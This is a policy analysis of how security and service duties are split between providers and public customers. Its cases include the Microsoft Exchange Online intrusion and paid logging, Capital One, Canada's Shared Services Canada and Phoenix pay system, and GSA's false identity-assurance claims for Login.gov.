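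| 11 July | Microsoft publishes its first account of the intrusion |
| 6 September | Microsoft publishes a probable explanation of how the group got the key |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |

The group got into accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board thought the group had probably concentrated on valuable and urgent targets, so the number of victims reflects the group's choices more than any limit Microsoft imposed.

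### The log that cost extra

The State Department detected the intruders with a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to the contents of mailboxes. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence. State's security team had used it to write an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for mail opened by programs that didn't normally open it. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated it.

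In *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, wrote that they knew of no other log or event that would have revealed the activity. CISA later imitated the group's method of copying email and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in this log. Any customer with the right licence could therefore have found the traces, but few if any of the other victims had bought it.

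The lack of a log also hampered the response. After warning the Commerce Department, Microsoft switched on the premium log there, but could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. Commerce then asked for the logs that Microsoft's own security teams used, and received only part of what it wanted. Microsoft first reported that the group accessed Commerce's data on 21 June, but audit logs it supplied later showed access on 6 June.

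British victims also lacked the log, so the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, had difficulty checking what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. The agency spent the first two days of its investigation collecting phones and other devices because Microsoft's initial advice had led it to suspect that the group was stealing tokens from them.

However, buying the log would not have been enough without staff who could analyse it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's team had three years' experience of investigating unusual access to mailboxes. A council with one security officer could have missed the intrusion even if it had been given the same log for free.

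Even so, charging for the log was a poor arrangement. State paid for the licence and the analysts, but its discovery also helped the 21 other organisations and every customer the group might have targeted next. Customers had reason to consider only their own benefit when deciding whether to buy the log, so too few were likely to buy it. Microsoft also had an awkward incentive, since it earned money by selling customers the means to notice its own failures.

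### Telling the victims

Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so it was responsible for much of the work of warning people. It sent text messages, emails and pop-up notices, which some people dismissed as spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked suspicious, so he changed it without using the link in the email. He learned of the breach from the FBI a month later. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it had identified.

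Employers also had trouble finding out who was affected. Some of the personal accounts belonged to government staff, but legal restrictions initially prevented Microsoft from naming them to their agencies. Microsoft suggested that the government obtain a warrant. The agencies were in a better position to help these employees, but for a time didn't know who they were.

Microsoft's public explanation was wrong too. In September 2023 it wrote that the group had most probably taken the key from a "crash dump", a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it took six months to publish a correction, and only after repeated questions from the Board. It had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board reasonably disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the cause would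 have thought its service safer than the evidence justified. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

### What the Board found and what Microsoft changed

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The most persuasive evidence is the comparison with Microsoft's competitors. After an attack in 2009, Google redesigned its system so that it could check many tokens against a record of those it had issued, and it replaced keys automatically where possible. Amazon's system signed each request separately, which limited what a thief could do with a stolen signature. Each safeguard the Board recommended was already in use at at least one major provider, so Microsoft could hardly argue that they were impractical.

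A responsibility matrix would have correctly assigned protection of the signing key to Microsoft. CISA and the FBI described all the measures needed to stop the intrusion as Microsoft's responsibility. But the Board found that the government's security rules did not consistently require sound management of keys and tokens. An agency could therefore have complete paperwork for a control it relied on its provider to handle, and still depend on a seven-year-old key that should have been retired.

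After criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would offer enhanced logging for free, CIO Dive reported. The Board recommended that all cloud providers go further by logging all access to customers' business data, including their own access, keeping the logs for at least six months and giving them to customers at no extra charge. It also asked FedRAMP to require free logs.

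Providers would still have to pay to store the logs, and would presumably recover the money through their general prices. That seems fairer than charging only the customers careful enough to ask for logs, since everyone benefits when one customer spots an intruder.

The Board had no power to fine Microsoft or enforce any of this. But it did make the company explain itself in public, and its persistence was probably a major reason for the correction of March 2024. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members.

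### Capital One

In 2019, a former Amazon engineer exploited a badly configured firewall in Capital One's systems on Amazon's cloud and copied data about roughly 106 million people in the United States and Canada. In August 2020 the American bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for being slow to correct the problems. The regulator did not fine Amazon. Capital One also agreed to pay $190 million to settle its customers' claims. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, argued that Amazon shared the blame, because an intruder could get login credentials from one of its services through a type of attack that its competitors had protected against. Amazon maintained that its service had worked as designed. In November 2019 it released a version more resistant to the attack,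 but left cloud customers to decide whether to require it.

### Who had the duty, who could have acted and who paid

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a case for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In some of these breaches, a different party had the duty or bore the cost.

| Failure | Who had the duty on paper | Who could have acted most cheaply | Who has paid |
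|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake: no second login check | Each customer | Snowflake, through its default | Two customers, $13.5 million in settlements; other claims remain |
| Exchange Online: stolen key | Microsoft | Microsoft | Mainly the victims, in lost secrets and investigation costs |
| Exchange Online: unnoticed intrusion | Microsoft for its own systems, customers for their mailboxes | Microsoft, by supplying the log | State, for its licence; later Microsoft, in lost sales |
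| Capital One: misconfigured firewall | The bank | The bank; Amazon could have limited the damage | The bank, $80 million in fines and $190 million to customers |

Snowflake's place in the third column is debatable. Any one customer could easily switch on the second check, and customers knew better than Snowflake how sensitive their data was. But thousands of customers each had to remember to do it, while Snowflake could make one change for all of them. The best division was probably the one Snowflake later moved towards, in which the provider switches the check on and the customer handles the exceptions. A customer that forgets its duty is then still fairly safe.

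The payments are weaker evidence of fault than they look. Companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, including the cost of fighting them. Capital One's fine came from a regulator that mainly supervises banks, which helps explain why the bank was the one that paid. The Exchange Online intrusion was more clearly the provider's fault than either of the other breaches, but the body that investigated it could not impose a penalty.

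A division of duties should therefore settle two things that the usual matrix leaves out. The first is who chooses the default for each setting, and whether that default is safe for a customer who never looks at it. The second is who must supply the records that a monitoring duty depends on, how far back they go and at what price. A public body that agrees to read a sample of its chatbot's conversations every week can't do so unless somebody has stored them. The Commerce Department had to start its log after the intruders had already got in, whereas the Government Digital Service stores GOV.UK Chat's conversations itself, so it would have a history to examine if something went wrong.

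## Canada's shared IT and payroll services

Canadian government departments must get their email, data centres and networks from Shared Services Canada (SSC), so they can't threaten to switch suppliers as a company unhappy with Snowflake's settings or Microsoft's prices can. SSC is a shared service, a central body that runs a function for many public bodies. Departments stayed accountable for public services and staff pay after much of the information and power they needed had moved to central bodies. This happened even though SSC and its customers belong to the same government and neither side profits from the other's mistakes, which ought to make duties easier to divide.

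### One supplier for 43 departments

The Canadian government announced Shared Services Canada (SSC) in August 2011, and it became a department the next year. It took over 485 data centres, 50 networks and about 23,400 servers from 43 departments and agencies. These bodies had run their equipment to widely varying standards, and federal auditors had warned in 2010 that ageing systems might break down, so moving it all to a single specialist operator was a reasonable remedy.

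The division of duties was much like that between a cloud provider and its customers. SSC ran the infrastructure. Each department kept its own applications, data and desktop devices, and stayed accountable for delivering its programmes and keeping them secure. The departments gave up their machines, and the government transferred roughly what they had been spending on them from their budgets to SSC.

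The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Information Technology Shared Services* (2015) reports that in the early years of Shared Services Canada (SSC), each of the 43 departments had a "business arrangement" in which SSC promised to maintain the department's previous level of service. But SSC had not recorded those levels when it took over, so neither side could check whether SSC was keeping the promise.

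SSC also had almost 3,000 other agreements with departments, mainly to charge them for new or optional services. The auditors examined 50. Most set no targets for the level of service, and more than half did not specify each side's role in maintaining it. The auditors asked to see the reports that SSC had committed to provide under 10 of the agreements. SSC had delivered reports under only one, and those covered only some of the services.

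None of the 50 agreements with departments committed SSC to meeting security expectations and reporting on them. Almost half referred to general terms under which SSC would assess security risks and share its findings. The auditors asked for three of these assessments, but they did not exist. All seven departments the auditors consulted were concerned about the lack of security reports.

The auditors did not test the security controls, so SSC may have been protecting the servers well, but the departments had no way to tell. An American agency that inherits a control from a cloud provider can at least read an independent assessor's evidence, whereas these departments had little more than another department's general promise.

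SSC wasn't well placed to discover its own failings either. It had planned to survey departments on their satisfaction. Instead, it presented its own assessment at senior meetings, and some departments disputed it. With few targets, no survey and customers who couldn't leave, SSC faced few consequences for poor service.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 4, Information Technology Shared Services* (2016) records SSC's defence. Its president, Ron Parker, told the committee that SSC had inherited services of varying quality, in most cases without any service agreement. Its chief operating officer added that most departments had lacked the systems to measure their own performance. This explains the missing figures in 2011 but is a weaker excuse for 2015, because SSC could have started measuring as soon as it took over the equipment.

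By March 2016 SSC had set expectations for five priority services, including email and application hosting. These expectations covered each service's hours, its availability and the time SSC would take to restore it. SSC promised to do the same for its remaining services by the end of the year. It had also sent departments a satisfaction questionnaire.

### Forty minutes without emergency radio

The audit's most alarming example is an outage in Saskatchewan. In 2010 the province asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, to manage its emergency radio service. More than 9,000 first responders relied on the service, including municipal police, firefighters and ambulance crews. A network switching centre controlled over 250 radio sites and 13 dispatch centres.

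In 2011 SSC took over the switching centre and began sharing responsibility for the radio service with the RCMP. It did not set up an agreement on who could change the network, or a formal way for each side to warn the other of a change and its likely effects.

On 24 March 2014, SSC accidentally made a critical feature unavailable while changing the network to match its standard for shared networks. For 40 minutes, first responders throughout Saskatchewan could not reach the dispatch centres by radio, receive calls from them or talk to each other. They fell back on their personal mobile phones, which had patchy coverage and, in some remote communities, none.

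The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that an adequate change process, with proper testing and user acceptance, would have let the RCMP ensure that SSC avoided the outage. That seems right, although no process guarantees that somebody will spot the fault. SSC understood its network standard and the RCMP knew what the radios had to do, but the RCMP could not test a change it had not heard about. A public body that deploys a model is in the same position if the provider changes the model without notice.

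SSC also had trouble with the incident duty. It kept a list of critical systems to decide which outages mattered most, but could not show that departments had agreed to the list. For eight of the 43 departments, the list contained no critical business services.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Cyber Security of Government Networks and Systems* (2025) examined how Shared Services Canada shares the job of protecting federal systems with the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets policy, and Communications Security Establishment Canada, which runs sensors that detect attacks. In January 2024, a lack of information sharing delayed the government's response to a significant attack and gave the attacker longer access to personal information. TechInformed reported a seven-day delay in the response to one attack.

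SSC still had no complete, up-to-date inventory of the government's devices, although it had begun a project in 2017 to produce one. Only 63 of the 85 organisations that had to use its secure internet service did so. A proposed platform for sharing information during attacks had received no funding.

Shared Services Canada (SSC) has improved some arrangements in response to audits. Its *Auditor General's Report on Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* acknowledges a finding that SSC could not clearly separate the tax agency's usage on its bill for call-centre services. In July 2025, SSC awarded a replacement contract that defines the roles of SSC and the agency and provides stronger financial oversight.

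### Phoenix and "shared accountability"

Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, failed on a much larger scale. It replaced a 40-year-old system that paid about 22 billion Canadian dollars a year to 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. (All dollar amounts in the rest of this section are Canadian.) Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that administers federal pay, led the project and moved the payroll work of 46 departments to a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The other 55 kept their own pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors.

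According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), all departments had a "shared accountability" to pay employees. The tasks were more distinct than that phrase suggests.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Set pay rules | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, with its Secretariat |
| Design and customise the software | IBM, under contract to PSPC |
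| Lead the project and run the system | PSPC |
| Supply accurate staff data on time | Each department |
| Enter changes to pay | The pay centre for 46 departments; the other 55 for themselves |
| Review pay and authorise it | Each department |
| Decide to launch | Three PSPC executives |

Most of these rows are clear enough. But under "shared accountability", every party was marked as accountable for whether employees received the right pay, the result everyone cared about, so no single party answered for it.

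It was also hard for departments to do their part. The auditors looked closely at seven of PSPC's customer departments and found that PSPC had never given them a complete list of what Phoenix would do, or a chance to approve it. Most departments also had to authorise pay without information about the system's outstanding security and privacy risks, which PSPC withheld because it considered the information too sensitive or incomplete.

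### Cutting the system to fit the budget

In spring 2012 IBM told PSPC that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and launch, but the Treasury Board had approved only $155 million in 2009. PSPC didn't ask the Board for more money or tell it what PSPC would have to give up. The three executives in charge worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget.

The Phoenix executives removed or deferred more than 100 important functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, which an employee might be owed after temporarily doing a superior's job. They planned to add these functions only after all 101 departments had moved to Phoenix. They also cut the gap between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two, which left little time to learn from the first.

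PSPC had identified 984 functions that its pay advisers would need at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing when departments started using Phoenix. Of the other 81, 20% had failed PSPC's tests, and PSPC did not retest those. It never tested Phoenix as a whole, and it did not complete the final testing by pay advisers. It had invited six departments to take part in that testing, and four of them told the auditors that the criteria for passing a test were unclear.

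PSPC had also planned a pilot in one department to test Phoenix in a real setting while the old system kept handling pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch.

PSPC finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and did not test it. The plan mostly covered a complete breakdown, not a system that kept running but paid people the wrong amounts. It didn't specify the tasks needed to carry it out or who would be responsible for them. On 15 February 2016, nine days before the launch, PSPC sent the plan to departments and asked them to write their own.

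The pay centre was not ready either. Before the reform, each pay adviser handled an average of 184 employees' files. PSPC expected 200 after it centralised the work and at least 400 once Phoenix was running. Most of the $70 million a year that the government hoped to save depended on these productivity gains. In July 2015, PSPC learned that advisers in Miramichi could handle only about 150 files each, largely because many were new to the job. The centre could therefore manage about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had, but the executives still sent it another 92,000.

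Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. By April 2017, about 51% of employees had an error in their pay on the payday auditors checked, up from 30% a year earlier. In June 2017, uncorrected errors totalled more than $520 million in underpayments and overpayments.

### Who could have stopped the launch

The project's approval documents gave the decision to the three executives. They knew about the failed tests, the missing functions and the security risks, but the auditors found that the executives put the schedule and the budget ahead of whether the system worked.

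The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) includes testimony from Beth Bell of IBM that the executives told her Phoenix had to be fully live by April 2016 because the pay advisers had already received their notices. This was a real difficulty, since the old system needed people to run it, but the project had created it by getting rid of experienced staff before anyone knew whether Phoenix worked. The executives' claim is also a good example of the "no choice" excuse that Thompson distrusts, because delay was possible, though it would have been expensive and embarrassing.

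The executives reported to PSPC's deputy minister, who in Canada is a department's most senior civil servant, not a politician. The deputy minister heard about Phoenix only from them. They chaired ten of the project's 11 committees or supervised the people who did, and they relayed the advice of the eleventh. On 18 February they told the deputy minister that everything was ready, without mentioning the significant problems they knew about.

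Other sources of advice failed as well. PSPC's internal auditors planned four audits of Phoenix and did none. PSPC hired S.i. Systems to review whether Phoenix was ready, but the executives approved the firm's questions and its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that the launch could go ahead, despite its significant concerns about security and contingency plans.

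The deputy minister's ignorance is only a partial excuse, because the job included a duty to ensure proper oversight. However, three people held the job during the seven-year project, so the last of them inherited a poor arrangement.

The Treasury Board Secretariat had better information because departments' concerns had led it to hire the consultancy Gartner in December 2015. On 11 February 2016, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old system in parallel to provide correct results for comparison. The Secretariat sent the report to PSPC before the launch, but the executives did not consider its recommendations. The deputy minister did not hear about its warnings, although the Secretariat could have made sure that he did.

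The departments also knew about problems with Phoenix. In January 2016, some warned PSPC, through checklists it had asked them to complete, that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none. PSPC turned the checklists into summary reports that rated departments as ready, and it later could not explain to the auditors how it had calculated some of the ratings. Fourteen departments, including some of the largest, also told PSPC that they had significant concerns, including that roles and responsibilities for Phoenix were unclear.

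On 29 January, PSPC presented its plans to more than 30 deputy ministers and their associates. It told them that Phoenix had over 100 outstanding defects, but that staff could work around these by hand. The deputies had to rely on that assurance, much as American agencies later relied on one from Login.gov. They were legally required to pay their employees, yet none sat on a body that oversaw the project, and this meeting had no authority to challenge the launch.

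IBM helped reduce Phoenix's scope to fit the project's budget. It also recommended delaying the launch and rolling the system out gradually, but as a contractor it could only advise.

So several parties knew enough to object, and the deputy minister probably had enough power to intervene. Only the three executives clearly had both the information and the power, and they also had the strongest reason to finish on time.

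### Whom they blamed

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada called the Phoenix pay system an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". It criticised the management of Public Services and Procurement Canada as a whole, and judged the executives' decision to launch unreasonable given the information they had. Its audit does not assess any minister's role.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts was angrier and more specific. Its members listed the executives' failures and said they were "appalled and angry" that the only penalty had been the loss of one year's performance pay. Some of the criticism was a little unfair. For instance, the committee blamed the executives for not carrying out the four internal audits, which was the job of PSPC's internal auditors. Marie Lemay, PSPC's deputy minister by the time of the hearing, said there had been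 no bad intentions.

Employees and taxpayers bore most of the cost. A Senate committee estimated from PSPC's figures that unplanned government spending would reach about $2.2 billion. *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by PSAC, a union of federal employees, objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop publicly reporting the system's costs. If the government follows that recommendation, Parliament and voters will find it harder to hold anyone to account for the remaining costs.

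The auditors recommended that the Treasury Board Secretariat commission independent reviews before major decisions on government-wide IT projects and send the conclusions to the responsible deputy minister. They also wanted the heads of affected departments to take part in oversight. These measures would have changed what officials knew in February 2016. PSPC and the Secretariat agreed with the recommendations.

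### Dayforce, the replacement

The government is preparing to replace Phoenix, along with about 30 personnel systems, with a commercial product called Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) concludes that PSPC and the Treasury Board Secretariat were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate, timely pay and value for money. But the auditors did not examine the testing or development of Dayforce, where Phoenix had one of its worst failures.

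The new division of duties is clearer in some ways. The Secretariat, as "business owner", defines what the system has to do and checks that it does it. PSPC, as "project owner", has to deliver it. Departments still supply much of the data and authorise pay. All of them still have "shared accountability" for paying people correctly, the same phrase the auditors used in 2018.

Part of the trouble with sharing payroll work is that neither PSPC nor the departments measure the full time an employee waits for a pay change. A change typically passes from an employee or manager to the department and the pay centre, then back to the department for approval. PSPC counts only the time its advisers spend working on the request, not the time they wait for a department to supply or correct documents, or the time spent checking their work. A request that took two days of work after a three-month wait for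 a form could therefore count as a two-day job. PSPC also did not report whether departments had sent the pay centre the information it needed on time.

Accuracy figures can be similarly misleading. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) gives average pay accuracy as 98.4% at the end of 2025. The auditors report that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during the 2024–25 financial year. The two figures cover different periods and may both be right. If 1.6% of payments were wrong and the errors fell at random, about a third of employees paid fortnightly would have at least one error in a year.

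Existing pay errors could also carry over into Dayforce if PSPC does not clear the pay centre's backlog before the move. On 30 September 2025 the backlog was 233,653 transactions, affecting 133,619 employees. This was down from 410,270 transactions in April 2023, but 66% of those remaining were more than a year old. PSPC has concentrated on the backlogs of the departments that will move first, without fully assessing how this could affect the others.

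The government had also learned from Phoenix that it should simplify its pay rules before changing systems, but the Secretariat has made slow progress negotiating this with the unions. PSPC has therefore ordered three custom additions, at almost $4 million a year, to make Dayforce handle the existing rules. This is a sensible precaution against delay, but it works around a problem that only the Secretariat and the unions can solve.

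PSPC's preliminary estimate for the whole project, about $4.2 billion, excludes what departments will have to spend on preparing their data and staff. Departments could again be responsible for work that nobody has funded.

In January 2026 PSPC shortened the schedule by three years, aiming to move every department by March 2031. Running two payroll systems for longer would have been costly and complicated. The auditors warn that the change could leave less time for testing, training and clearing the backlog. The plan still compares well with Phoenix, because departments will move in several waves over about four years instead of two waves two months apart. The first wave, in 2027, is due to include PSPC itself, which gives the people in charge a personal interest in making the system work.

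The Government of Canada (2026) also describes new safeguards for the launch, including third-party assessments and independent confirmation, before major decisions, that the system, the pay centre and each organisation are ready. Interested parties will be responsible for challenging the government's readiness. This improves on January 2016, when the deputy ministers could only listen. The duty to challenge will matter more if one of those parties can also postpone the launch.

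### Britain's shared services

In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) found a similar mismatch between duties and powers. The Cabinet Office wants departments to share finance, personnel and other back-office systems in five groups, but nobody at the centre has both clear ownership of the plan and the means to make departments join. The Treasury and the Department for Education, which already have modern systems, have not firmly committed. The group serving staff overseas left recruitment out of its system because the Cabinet Office was building a central one. In October 2025 the Cabinet Office scaled that project back and left each group to provide its own, which the overseas group lacks the money to do. The overseas group has still been operating since December 2023. Its finance work was easier to move than its personnel work, partly because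 it already followed common processes, and finance was also the easiest function to prepare in most of the other groups. Finance standards are now part of NOVA, a government reference model that sets out the steps in each process, who is responsible for them and what controls apply. Departments that adopt such a model can avoid designing the same process several times and can compare their data more easily. The National Audit Office puts the programme's expected lifetime net benefit at £1.0 billion.

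## Login.gov: agencies relied on an assurance that was false

Canadian departments had little evidence of how well Shared Services Canada was protecting their systems. The American agencies that used Login.gov had a written assurance about the service, but it was false.

Login.gov lets people use one account on many federal websites. GSA, the agency behind cloud.gov and FedRAMP, launched it in April 2017. For some websites, an agency only needs to know that the same person has come back. For others, such as those that pay benefits, it needs to know who the person is, and GSA offered to check this on the agency's behalf. From September 2018 to January 2022, GSA signed agreements claiming that its checks met, or were consistent with, a federal standard, although they had never done so.

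### What the standard required

NIST, the federal standards institute, issued the standard in June 2017, two months after the launch. It has three levels, and agencies choose one according to how much harm an impostor could do. At level 1, a website accepts whatever users say about themselves. Level 2, known as IAL2, requires evidence that the claimed person exists and that the user is that person. Level 3 adds a trained official who supervises the check.

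GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) divides an online check into three steps. "Resolution" works out which of the many John Smiths the user claims to be. "Validation" confirms that the driving licence or passport is genuine and its details are correct. "Verification" confirms that the user is the person the document describes. A thief with a stolen licence might pass the first two steps, because the licence is genuine and describes a real person.

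Ochoa (2023), in *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov*, her testimony to Congress as GSA's inspector general, explained that IAL2 requires either a physical comparison with the photo on a person's ID or a biometric one, which measures a characteristic such as the face. A clerk at a counter can make the physical comparison, but Login.gov had nobody comparing faces remotely, so it needed the biometric one. That meant asking for a selfie and having software match it to the photo on the licence.

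Login.gov didn't ask for a selfie. According to GAO, the data company LexisNexis examined images of the user's licence for tampering and checked that the name, date of birth and Social Security number belonged to the same person. Another service compared the licence with state records. LexisNexis then checked that the phone number was the user's, and Login.gov sent a code to that phone.

These checks had some value. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that Login.gov had replaced a login system that fraudsters were using to get into veterans' accounts, and a thief who stole someone's wallet would usually need their phone too. But a relative or former partner could quite easily have the licence, the number and the phone. A face match would make this impersonation much harder.

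### What the inspector general found

The GSA inspector general's March 2023 report, *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov’s Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, found that GSA knew Login.gov did not comply with the standard and misled its customers by failing to tell them. GSA had knowingly billed 22 agencies more than $10 million for services that included the supposed IAL2 checks.

| Date | What happened inside GSA | What GSA told customers |
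|---|---|---|
| From September 2018 | Login.gov has no face comparison | The service meets, or is consistent with, IAL2 |
| 2020 | Officials learn that the service falls short | No correction |
| 24 June 2021 | The director of the division running Login.gov suspends work on the biometric check | No correction |
| 3 February 2022 | GSA decides to notify customers | The service doesn't comply, because GSA won't use facial recognition |
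| March 2023 | The inspector general reports | The service never complied |

GSA also used the claim to raise money. In September 2021, three months after the director suspended work on the missing check, GSA told the Technology Modernization Board, which funds improvements to government systems, that Login.gov complied with IAL2. The board awarded it just over $187 million. The following February, GSA's deputy administrator wrote to the board that the proposal contained statements "that could be interpreted to say" the service met the guidelines, although GSA had stated this outright in the proposal.

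### Why nobody told the customers

Senior leaders of Login.gov and its parent division learned about the problem several times from 2020 onwards. Ochoa described a culture in which teams had considerable autonomy and saw little reason to refer decisions upwards. One person who worked on Login.gov told her investigators that "no one was at the wheel" for decisions about IAL2. The commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which was supposed to supervise the division, acknowledged that the division had long regarded oversight as a burden.

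The director cited concern that facial recognition could discriminate as the reason for suspending the biometric work. That is a reasonable ground for leaving the check out, because people may have trouble claiming benefits they are owed if the software fails more often to recognise members of their group. But it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the decision, and it can't explain the claims GSA had been making since 2018.

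Login.gov's document, database and phone checks may well have been good enough for some websites. But that was for each agency to decide, because it knew what an impostor could steal from its users. An agency that believed it had bought IAL2 had no reason to consider whether those checks were enough.

A federal instruction made agencies less likely to question Login.gov's assurance. OMB's *M-19-17* (2019), a memo from the White House budget office, told agencies to follow NIST's guidelines and to use shared services for identity checks "to the extent available". Login.gov appeared to satisfy both requirements. The memo allowed commercial shared services as well as federal ones, but an agency that rejected Login.gov would have had to justify doubting another part of the government, while one that accepted it could point to the memo and the signed agreement.

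GSA had the information and the power to correct the claim, but the people who would have had to do so had reasons to put it off. Admitting the truth would have put GSA's income from customers at risk, and later its bid for $187 million.

### What a customer could have checked

The simplest check would have been to open a Login.gov account. The standard was public, and an official who went through the identity check as an ordinary user would have noticed that it never involved their face. Someone unfamiliar with the rules couldn't have been sure from this that the assurance was false, but they would have had an obvious question to ask GSA.

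A customer could also have asked for a certificate. Jacob (2020) reported in *Kantara Initiative Welcomes the General Services Administration* that GSA planned to have Login.gov assessed by Kantara, an organisation that certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines. So from October 2020, any customer could have asked GSA how the assessment was going.

Asking GSA for its own paperwork would have been less useful, because it contained the same mistake. In 2019 GSA's chief information officer stated, in the document authorising Login.gov to operate, that the system could support level 1 or 2. A diligent official who requested that document could have taken it as confirmation of GSA's claim.

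The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was more careful than most. TIGTA (2024), the IRS's inspector general, reported that in June 2023 the IRS was using Login.gov only for two applications that needed level 1. Accounting Today's *IRS questions security of planned ID verification system* reported that the IRS had assessed the risks of wider use and found, among other things, that Login.gov lacked extra protection for people at high risk of identity theft. At a meeting in March 2023, the chief privacy officer expressed "significant concerns" about exposing 10,000 taxpayers to those risks. The IRS postponed the launch, while the budget office and others kept pressing it to go ahead.

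The IRS's example shows that a customer could refuse, but not that a typical customer would have discovered the false claim. GSA had already admitted in February 2022 that the service did not comply, and the IRS is a very large agency with its own privacy and security specialists.

Smaller agencies use shared services partly to avoid this work. The Department of Agriculture told GAO that Login.gov saved it money because its staff spent less time keeping up with changes to NIST's standards. Much of that saving would have disappeared if all 22 customers had repeated GSA's checks. A better arrangement is for one independent assessor to examine the service and for every customer to read the result, much as FedRAMP has assessors validate the controls that customers inherit.

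Customers also had trouble monitoring the service. The Department of Labor asked GSA for a dashboard showing sign-ins to its applications as they happened, so that it could spot security threats. GSA said it would consider one but gave no date.

### Withdrawing a claim

A responsibility matrix would have listed GSA as accountable and responsible for the identity check, and the agency's column would have read "inherited". The duty was assigned to the right party, but the entry was untrue, and a matrix doesn't show whether its entries are true.

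An "inherited" entry therefore needs evidence showing who tested the safeguard, which version of the standard they tested it against, and when the result expires. The supplier also needs to have a duty to tell customers promptly when the claim stops being true, or when it finds out that the claim never was. These requirements matter at least as much for foundation models, because an agency could have noticed that Login.gov didn't ask for a selfie by using the service, but using a chatbot doesn't show an agency how the provider tested the model.

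When GSA withdrew its claim of compliance in February 2022, it correctly told customers that Login.gov did not comply. But it blamed the decision on facial recognition, which led them to believe that the service had complied until then. An agency deciding which users to check again might have started with those who joined after June 2021, even though the problem went back to Login.gov's first IAL2 customer. A useful notice has to give the date from which the claim was false, what the service was actually doing, and which users were affected.

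The supplier should normally have this duty, because it is likely to learn of the problem first. But it also has the most to lose by speaking up, so leaving the decision to the team that sells the service is risky. The contract could let customers stop paying for a safeguard once the claim about it proves false. GSA kept billing for IAL2 after its own notice.

Ochoa recommended that GSA adopt a policy of clearly telling each customer whether Login.gov met all applicable NIST standards. She also asked for better management controls and a review of the bills. GSA agreed to all five of her recommendations.

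Sonny Hashmi, the commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, called the misrepresentations "completely unacceptable" in MeriTalk's *GSA Officials Misled Federal Agencies on Login.gov Compliance*, but added that GSA itself had found and referred the problem. The inspector general did begin her work after GSA's lawyers contacted her in April 2022, but officials in the programme had known about the problem for about two years by then. At a hearing in March 2023, lawmakers heard that none of the employees identified as having misled customers still worked at GSA, according to Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics*.

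As a result, the Small Business Administration paused its plans to use Login.gov and carried out extra reviews of its costs and security. Twelve of the 21 large agencies using the service told GAO that its failure to meet IAL2 was a problem for them. GAO noted in a later report that several had bought commercial identity checks in addition to Login.gov or instead of it. These purchases reduced the savings that a shared service was meant to bring.

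### Two products with honest labels

GSA began testing a selfie check with one agency in May 2024. Kantara certified the new service on 25 September, and GSA announced this the following month in *General Services Administration’s Login.gov announces certification of Identity Assurance Level 2 (IAL2)*. The software compares the selfie only with the photo on the user's own document.

GSA kept the older check as a separate product. Login.gov's *Identity Verification Overview* sets out the differences.

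| | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Meets IAL2 | No | Yes, assessed by Kantara |
| Selfie for online checks | No | Yes |
| Confirmation by post if the phone check fails | Yes, for online checks | No |
| Price | Same | Same |

This is a good solution to the disagreement over facial recognition, because agencies can now choose the weaker check knowing that it is weaker. GSA says in *Is IAL2 right for you?* that it does not determine the appropriate level for its customers. Both levels cost the same, so an agency can weigh the risk of fraud against the risk of shutting out legitimate users without considering its budget.

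People who don't want to take a selfie can finish the process at one of about 18,000 post offices, where a clerk compares their face with their document. They still have to start online and pass a phone check, so this doesn't help people without a suitable phone number. Lack of documents can also be an obstacle, and Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2025) estimates that one in ten adults has no valid driving licence or state identity card.

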